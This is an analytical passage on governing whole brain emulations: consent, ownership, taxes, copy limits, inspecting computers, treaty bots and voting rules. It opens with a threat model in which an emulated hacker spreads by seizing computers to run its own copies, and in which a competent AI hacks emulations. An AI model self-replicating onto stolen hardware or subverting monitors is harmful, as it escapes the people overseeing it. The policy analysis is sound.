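In Hanson's economy, rent limits the number of copies because each one has to earn enough to pay for its computer, but a copy running on a stolen computer has no rent to pay. If an emulated expert in network intrusion took over enough machines each month to run one more copy of itself, and every new copy did the same, there would be 1,024 copies after ten months. If each copy needed 20,000 chips, they would need 20.5 million in total, slightly more than the world had in March 2026, and the owners would have noticed long before then. If each needed only two chips, the total would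 be about 2,000, which could go unnoticed among the machines of a few large companies.

The 2014 paper includes a scenario titled "The Attacker Always Wins". If attackers always won, no one could keep exclusive control of an emulation file for long, and whoever had most recently broken into a country's computers would control them. Whoever emulated the best hacker would also have an advantage, because they could make thousands of copies of that person. A government that expected to lose its data centres to a rival's copies would have a strong reason to strike first, with hackers or bombs.

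The same reader thought that the outcome might be even worse than the paper concluded if other AI came first, because a highly competent AI would probably find it fairly easy to hack or enslave an emulation. This concern seems more pressing in 2026, when AI systems can already find and exploit some software flaws by themselves. An emulated expert would then be an expensive addition to existing attackers.

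### Open or closed research

Eckersley and Sandberg conclude that openness would make brain emulation safer if the computers running emulations can be kept secure, but may be more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They cite some arguments that computers can be secured, and so tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free, open-source software.

If computers were secure, open research would mainly stop one project from keeping the technology to itself. If the first project published its results, a second team could skip the costly experiments on how synapses change and pay only for its own scan. Outsiders could also check the software for faults or for hidden changes to how an emulation behaves. But few teams could afford a scan, so openness alone would probably leave several teams with the technology, rather than dozens.

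If computers aren't secure, publishing the software helps thieves too. Someone who stole a scan from a closed project might not know how to run it, but if the project were open, they could download everything else they needed. A project could still share its code and measurements while guarding the files of the people it had emulated, who would then lose little privacy.

Preventing the theft of files means protecting one or two large data centres, which could be guarded and cut off from the internet. This looks achievable for a well-funded government, though the protection has to hold for decades and a single theft can't be undone. Preventing the theft of computing power is much harder because everyone has to protect their own machines, and AI helps both attackers find flaws and defenders fix them. In 2026, it would be unwise to count on ordinary networks being secure enough for a world where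 emulations are cheap. That weakens the case for complete openness and is a good reason to keep scans offline.

### Whether a secret project would stay secret

Keeping the research secret works only if the secrecy lasts. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* finds it implausible that a single large, well-funded project could do all the difficult work in secret and finish before anything leaked. Emulation would take many years, and long before the project had a complete mind, it would produce useful partial results, such as an accurate model of one type of neuron or a method for copying a small piece of cortex.

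These results would spread even if nobody stole a file, because staff change jobs and take what they know with them. Outsiders who merely learn that something is possible may also put far more effort into it. The essay compares emulation with AI safety research, where discoveries made by people trying to make advanced AI safe reached people trying to make it more powerful. According to the essay, researchers who kept to themselves were too isolated to solve the safety problem.

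The essay also names Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding that wants to discover the "core algorithm" of the brain, as a likely user of leaks. The author expects Flourish and others to adopt any cheaper or more accurate method of studying brain function, and mainly fears that this would speed up dangerous AI. For the concentration of power, it matters more that a leak would probably first reach a few well-connected companies and intelligence services, while everyone else still believed the project was years from success.

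The essay argues that a project couldn't avoid partial results by copying the brain without learning how it works, because the team would need small models to test its methods and machine learning to fill gaps in its data. Sandberg and Randal Koene, the founder of Carboncopies, were less worried at the 2019 workshop, concluding that emulation wouldn't necessarily reveal much of use to AI researchers. Wiley suggests this is because a team can reproduce low-level processes in neurons without understanding the algorithms that make a brain intelligent. This view fits research on wiring and single cells fairly well. It fits the slow learning rules less well, because an emulation can't keep working for months without them, and they are what AI developers would most want to copy.

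Open research has this problem too, because publication would give AI developers the same results without a leak. The essay describes one case in which secrecy might work, where Flourish or another company has already discovered the brain's main algorithms but hasn't yet built a dangerous AI with them. An emulation project would then have little left to give away, and it might finish quickly, which would leave less time for leaks.

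## Rules proposed for scanning, copying and voting

Few people who have thought hard about emulation want to ban it. Most of their proposals would regulate one of five things: who may be scanned, who may hold the file, how many copies may run, who may inspect the computers, or how copies vote. A rule about one usually depends on a rule about another. For instance, a limit on copies would achieve little if nobody could find out how many were running.

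### What present law reaches

A scan would start with a dead person's brain, so the laws on donated bodies would apply first. American states have versions of the Uniform Anatomical Gift Act, which lets people leave their bodies for transplants, treatment, teaching or research. In Britain, the Human Tissue Act 2004 makes it an offence to store or use a dead person's tissue for research without consent. Both laws deal with physical material, and neither limits how many copies a laboratory may run after it has turned a brain into a two-petabyte file.

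Privacy laws mostly cover data from living people. Colorado and California added neural data to their lists of sensitive personal information in 2024. Montana and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2025, and Connecticut's took effect in July 2026. Lawmakers were mainly thinking of companies that sell brain-reading headsets. Colorado and California define neural data as information from measuring nervous system activity, whereas a scan records the structure of a brain whose activity has stopped. The European Union's data protection regulation doesn't apply to the dead, although member states can make their own rules.

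Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, a headset maker, to delete a former senator's brain data. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, under which governments should protect mental privacy and freedom of thought.

Neural organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory, raise a related worry that researchers might make something that can suffer. Researchers who grow them work mostly under the ordinary rules on donated cells and voluntary guidelines from the International Society for Stem Cell Research. These rules and guidelines would affect the experiments on cultured neurons that an emulation project needs, but would have little bearing on the emulation itself, since an organoid has none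 of its donor's memories.

Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that refuse legal personhood to artificial intelligence. Neither law mentions emulation, but a company that held an emulation would have an obvious reason to argue that they covered it. No country is known to have passed a law that mentions emulation, so whoever held the first one would start with few limits beyond their contract with the person who was scanned.

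### Consent to being copied

In most proposals the main condition for a scan is the original's consent. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023), a list of very tentative claims, also includes the claim that a mind capable of informed consent shouldn't work without giving it. But Bostrom and Shulman think consent is not enough, because copying would let employers fill a whole industry with copies of the one person in a million who would agree to almost any terms, whereas today they can exploit that person only once. They would therefore also regulate copying to prevent lives that aren't good enough, even if the copies approved of being made.

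Sandberg suggested in 2014 that people should assume an emulation has the same mental properties as its original and treat it accordingly. Under this principle, the first human emulation would have a claim to the care a patient receives, even while scientists argued about whether it felt anything. This is a good rule for a laboratory, but a company that had spent billions on a scan would have to apply it against its own interests.

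*3. Uploading*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that anyone who knew uploading meant becoming a slave or a second-class citizen would presumably refuse, and would campaign for emulations' rights while still alive. It concludes that a society has to choose between effectively forbidding emulation and granting emulations rights. The post allows one exception, for people who see uploading as their only way to avoid death. That is a large exception, because the first people emulated may well be terminally ill, and they would set the precedent while having the most reason to accept bad terms.

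### Who may hold the file

Hanson opposed letting anyone own an emulation as property, and preferred that investors recover their money through loans. To make the loans safe, he suggested that lenders could refuse anyone whose fellow copy had deliberately defaulted, or lend to a whole clan of copies at once. He also thought courts could hold all the copies responsible for a crime by any one of them, with fines where possible and insurance to spread the cost. These rules would give each copy a strong interest in watching the others. They would also favour clans with firm central control, so a clan's leaders could end up with much of the power that an owner would have had.

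He wanted everyone else to share in the gains by owning part of the firms that lend to emulations. How much people gained would depend heavily on the size of the stake. In the earlier invented example, a holder with a small advantage in many trades made $1.1 trillion a year. If a government took 10% of that company and gave every person in the world an equal share, each would receive about $14 a year. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a much larger share: the people alive when digital minds arrive should control perhaps 10% of all accessible natural resources and wealth, broadly distributed. They don't say who would carry out the transfer.

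Suppose a clan spends $10 million training one of its copies as a surgeon. If that copy could sell itself to a competitor, who then made a thousand more, clans would have little reason to pay for such training again. Bostrom and Shulman think the law might have to restrict a copy's ability to sell its valuable skills. A strict restriction would come close to ownership of a mind. A narrower rule could let the surgeon move to another hospital but forbid that hospital to copy the surgeon without paying the clan.

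Bostrom and Shulman compare stealing a digital mind to kidnapping and human trafficking, which would justify much heavier penalties than current laws impose for software piracy. They also propose letting an earlier saved state of an emulation review and veto later changes to its mind. This could protect emulated workers from an employer who edits them to be more obedient, but the employer would probably store the saved states too, and could consult whichever one was likely to agree.

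### Taxing copies or limiting them

Hanson recommended that politicians who felt they had to act should tax emulations and their copies and give the money to the people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would then grow more slowly than with no tax, but faster than if nobody could make copies.

If competition pushed the price of emulated work down to the $5 an hour it costs to run a copy, a tax of $5 an hour would raise the price to $10, a fifth of what the human programmer in the earlier example charged. If a billion copies each worked 2,000 hours a year, the tax would bring in $10 trillion a year, or $1,250 for every person in the world. That is about 90 times as much as the 10% stake in one dominant company would bring in.

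Hanson pointed out that, if each copy is counted separately, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich, since each copy would have far less than the average biological person. He also warned that especially heavy taxes might make emulations more likely to revolt. A government would need to tax enough to support its citizens without giving a billion workers a shared grievance. It would also have to identify the losers correctly, which Hanson admitted politicians often fail to do.

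The bioethicist James Hughes thought such measures far too weak. In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg* he called Hanson's future a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson objected, and their exchange on a mailing list was published as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (2007). Hughes wanted a guaranteed basic income, a limit on how many emulations anyone could make, and a slower transition if the economy began doubling every few weeks. He also suggested labour laws, including a maximum working week of 50 hours, a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and a rule that every emulation spend at least 30% of its computing time on its own interests.

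Some of these laws would cost little. If 30% of a copy's time were its own, an hour of its work would cost $7.14 of computer time instead of $5. The 50-hour week would be easier to evade, because an employer could pause the copy between shifts. The employer would then be obeying the law even though the copy spent its entire life working.

Hanson accepted that governments could pass such laws but thought the laws couldn't raise pay very much. Keeping wages far above the cost of making another copy would require preventing most copies from existing, and he described the controls this would need as far more draconian than China's limits on births. He and Hughes disagreed about ethics as much as economics. Hughes held that only existing people have rights, so preventing a copy wrongs nobody. Hanson thought that creating someone with a life worth living is a good act, so preventing billions of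 such lives would be a serious objection to the controls, though not necessarily a decisive one.

They also couldn't agree on who would count as poor. A clan of a million copies that each earn $10,000 a year is rich as a group, with a combined income of $10 billion, but each member is poorer than a biological pensioner on $20,000. Hughes replied that he would take from the rich and give to the poor, and later admitted that the question of clans troubled him. Hanson leaned towards counting each copy separately, because copies soon have different experiences.

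Hanson illustrated the problem of enforcing a legal wage with an emulation called John Smith. The computer for one copy costs $1 a year, but the legal wage is $100 a year. John's new business needs 10,000 workers, who would cost $1 million at the legal wage. If he secretly runs 10,000 copies of himself instead, they cost $10,000, and none of them will report him. To catch John, a government would have to inspect every computer that could run an emulation efficiently, or know how many workers each product requires. Hanson guessed that regulation could raise emulations' wages at most tenfold.

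John would be easy to catch at 2026 prices, because his 10,000 copies would need 200 million chips, about ten times the world's stock in March 2026. Limits on copying would work best in the early years, when copies are few and expensive, and would get harder to enforce as hardware became cheaper.

### Quotas, bonds and basic income

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, defend limits on copying emulations by asking what limits people would accept on their own reproduction. They imagine a machine that lets anyone turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. Societies would surely restrict its use, since a few enthusiasts could bankrupt the welfare system. They argue that if such limits would be fair for biological parents with that machine, similar limits would be fair for emulations.

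Suppose a town pays each of its 10,000 residents a basic income of $20,000 a year, at a total cost of $200 million. If a million copies moved in with an equal right to the payment, the same budget would give everyone about $198. Paying according to need would not protect the biological residents, because the money would do more good for copies, who might live for a year on what keeps a human alive for a day. The town would have to limit copying or treat some residents as worth less than others.

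Shulman and Bostrom mention that a government could limit copying by issuing a fixed number of permits, or by requiring whoever creates a copy to post a bond large enough to support it. At $5 an hour, running a copy for ten years would cost $438,000. A holder who wanted 10,000 copies would have to put up about $4.4 billion, roughly the low estimate for scanning a brain. The bond would protect copies from abandonment, but only the richest holders could have large clans. Permits would also restrict large clans to the richest holders if people could sell them.

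A limit on the total number of copies would also allow them all to come from one person. To ensure variety, a government would need to limit the copies of each person, which Hanson said would be necessary to prevent selection for people willing to work for very little. A cap of 100 copies per person would keep one clan from taking over a profession, but it would not stop a dictator, who might need no more than 100 loyal copies.

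### Inspecting the computers

Nearly all these rules depend on someone being able to see what computers are running. Bostrom and Shulman say that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware capable of housing digital minds, including privately owned machines. Otherwise the owner could secretly copy, imprison or torture those minds. Such oversight would go much further than present workplace inspections, because the police would have access to the computers running people's minds.

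Bostrom and Shulman suggest using a digital mind as an inspector. It would have full access to a company's computers, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memory of everything else. Anyone could check its software. A company could admit this inspector without losing its trade secrets, whereas a human inspector would remember the visit. In the chapter summaries of *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes police copies that would work in much the same way. The scheme is weakest where an owner can use cryptography to hide the computation, and Bostrom and Shulman concede that some things might become easier to conceal.

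Hughes thought cheap surveillance would force a useful public decision. He broke the speed limit every day on his way to work in Connecticut but had received only two tickets in ten years. If cameras caught every driver, voters would have to decide whether they wanted the limit. He expected a similar debate about emulation, though he admitted that democracies can spend huge sums on security and damage their own liberties.

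### Inspection teams from rival states

Even if a country's inspections were perfect, employers could move their copies abroad. Hanson pointed out that one "free wage zone" could undo a minimum wage everywhere else, and he and Hughes agreed that the rules would need global governance. Shulman reached the same conclusion because he expected competition from faster-growing rivals to make any one country's limits ineffective.

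Countries would sign a treaty only if they could check that others were keeping it. Shulman imagines two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies of a different person. They agree, for example, that neither will run more than 10 million copies. Copies from both governments form a joint team and inspect a data centre in the first state. If the team counts 12 million copies, the first state's member can't suppress the finding, because every member sees the same information and can raise the alarm alone. Having its own member on the team also protects the first state, because the second state's member can't invent a violation without a witness.

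Inspectors could learn a country's secrets, such as where its weapons are and which defences are weak. If they were regularly reset and could send only short, public messages, they couldn't take those secrets home, so each country could let foreign monitors go almost anywhere. He thought countries could build a single global authority by adding more governments to the arrangement.

In the *Propositions*, Bostrom and Shulman extend the idea to "treaty bots", digital minds built to enforce an agreement. Two rivals could design one together, though the more skilled side might hide a weakness in it. Alternatively, the less skilled side could design the bot, if it were able to, and let the other side check it. Using copies of real people would avoid the need to design a mind, but each side would have to trust that the person the other chose had no hidden orders.

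On 2026 hardware, a team of two would cost $80,000 an hour. A hundred teams working nonstop for a year would cost about $70 billion, which only the largest states could pay. The teams also couldn't exist until there was a working emulation, so they could police the use of emulation but not the race to build the first one.

### What inspection would concentrate

Besides visiting data centres, the monitors Shulman proposed would observe and test every member of the global citizenry for treaty violations. No government today knows that much about its own people, and under this scheme several governments would share that knowledge. The teams would protect each state from the others, but ordinary citizens would have no representative on any team. Two rival governments could come to fear their own populations more than each other.

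The resets would also concentrate power, because whoever chose the saved state would choose the inspectors' opinions, and no inspector would learn from what it saw on the job. Bostrom and Shulman say that exact copies of a committed enforcer could make a treaty or constitution extremely stable, whether it protected minority rights or kept a tyrant in place. They warn that such technology could make despots harder to overthrow, and recommend that several parts of society supervise any automated army or police force.

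Hughes wrote that a legitimate global authority that nobody can replace is a benevolent monarchy, and that people can only hope it stays benevolent. By that standard, a treaty that lapsed unless each country's parliament renewed it every few years would be much safer than a permanent one. But renewal helps only if the parliaments remain independent, which depends on who gets to vote.

### Counting votes

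Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom and Sandberg then worked, planned to study whether democracy could survive the copying of voters. *Ideas wanted*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asked readers for suggestions. If a company in the town with 10,000 biological voters ran a million copies of one former resident, and each copy could vote, the copies could outvote everyone else.

| Voting rule | Votes for the million copies | Their share of all votes |
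|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 1,000,000 | 99% |
| Votes weighted by speed, copies at human speed | 1,000,000 | 99% |
| Votes weighted by speed, copies at a thousandth of human speed | 1,000 | 9% |
| One vote shared among all copies of an original | 1 | 0.01% |

With one vote per copy, the company would need only 10,001 copies for a majority, not a million. At $5 an hour, it could run them for the hour of the election for about $50,000. A one-year residency requirement would raise the cost to about $438 million, unless paused copies also counted as residents. Identical paused copies need only one stored file, so the company could keep its majority on a few dozen hard drives. Hanson writes that one vote per emulation "works badly", and Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a society able to mass-produce loyal minds must either change one-person-one-vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

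Hanson considers votes weighted by speed more feasible. An emulation at half human speed would have half a vote, and a paused one would have none. He expects the cost of running an emulation to be roughly proportional to its speed, so a company with enough hardware for 1,000 copies at human speed would gain no votes by running a million slow ones instead. The system also has some fairness to it, since a faster emulation experiences more time under each government. But it gives votes in proportion to computing power, so someone could win an election by buying enough computers. A single emulation at 1,000 times human speed would have as many votes as 1,000 biological humans. Hanson adds that the system would require intrusive monitoring, since owners could lie about how fast their emulations were running.

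Under the rule in *3. Uploading*, an emulation inherits its original's vote and shares it with all later copies, and with the original if that person survives the scan. Nobody gains votes by copying, so of the three rules this one best prevents a holder from buying an election. Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar rule, under which anyone who creates duplicates of themselves must share their own voting power with them. Taken literally, their rule would leave the company's million copies with no vote, because a company has none to share.

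Sharing one vote is very harsh for the copies. Each would have a millionth of a vote, even though together they would be 99% of the town's people and might agree about little after ten years of separate lives. The post also divides one set of human rights among all the copies, which makes even less sense, because a millionth of a right not to be tortured protects nobody. Any workable version would have to give each copy full personal protection and divide only political power.

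The shared vote has other gaps. A generic emulation assembled from several donors' brains would have no single original to inherit a vote from. Emulated voters would also never die. If 100 of the town's residents died each year and all became emulations, the electoral roll would have as many emulations as living residents after a century. Bostrom and Shulman's proposal to limit the political power of illegally made copies would remove one reason to make them, but it would punish the copies for their maker's crime.

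Hughes proposed a compromise modelled on the US Congress, with one chamber representing personalities and another representing bodies. If each running copy counts as a body, the million copies would control the second chamber and the biological residents would control the first. Neither side could pass a law alone, which would protect each from the other. But existing laws would stay in force unless both sides agreed to change them, which would benefit whoever already owned the files and the computers.

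None of these systems can ensure that a copy votes freely. Before the election, the company could question copies from different saved states and register only those that gave the answers it wanted. A secret ballot would not help, because the company would already know what the copies thought. The shared vote limits the damage to one vote, while the other two rules would give the company control of the town. Even with a shared vote, a million well-coordinated copies could campaign, donate and lobby far more effectively than 10,000 neighbours, and Bostrom and Shulman note that current campaign finance laws assume groups can't coordinate so well.

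| Proposal | Who would enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Informed consent to scanning and copying | Courts and ethics boards | Dying or unusually compliant people may accept terrible terms |
| No ownership of emulations; investors lend to them instead | Courts, through loan contracts | Clan leaders may gain an owner's power over other copies |
| Broad ownership of the gains | Governments and investment funds | A small stake pays very little, and nobody has said who would transfer a large one |
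| Tax on copies | Tax authorities | Takes from poorer copies, and employers can move abroad |
| Permits, bonds or caps on copies | A licensing agency | Bonds favour rich holders, and caps are hard to enforce once computers are cheap |
| Labour laws for emulations | Labour inspectors | Copies that work for themselves won't complain |
| Inspection of private computers | Police, using inspectors that forget what they saw | Gives the state access to minds, and cryptography may defeat it |
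| Joint inspection by rival states | Teams of copies from each government | May grow into a permanent world authority that citizens can't remove |
| One vote per copy | Election officials | The largest holder wins |
| Votes weighted by speed | Election officials with access to computers | The owner of the most computing power wins |
| One vote per original | Election officials with records of every copy | Leaves most copies almost without a voice |
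| Two chambers, for personalities and bodies | A constitution and its courts | Deadlock preserves whatever the owners already have |
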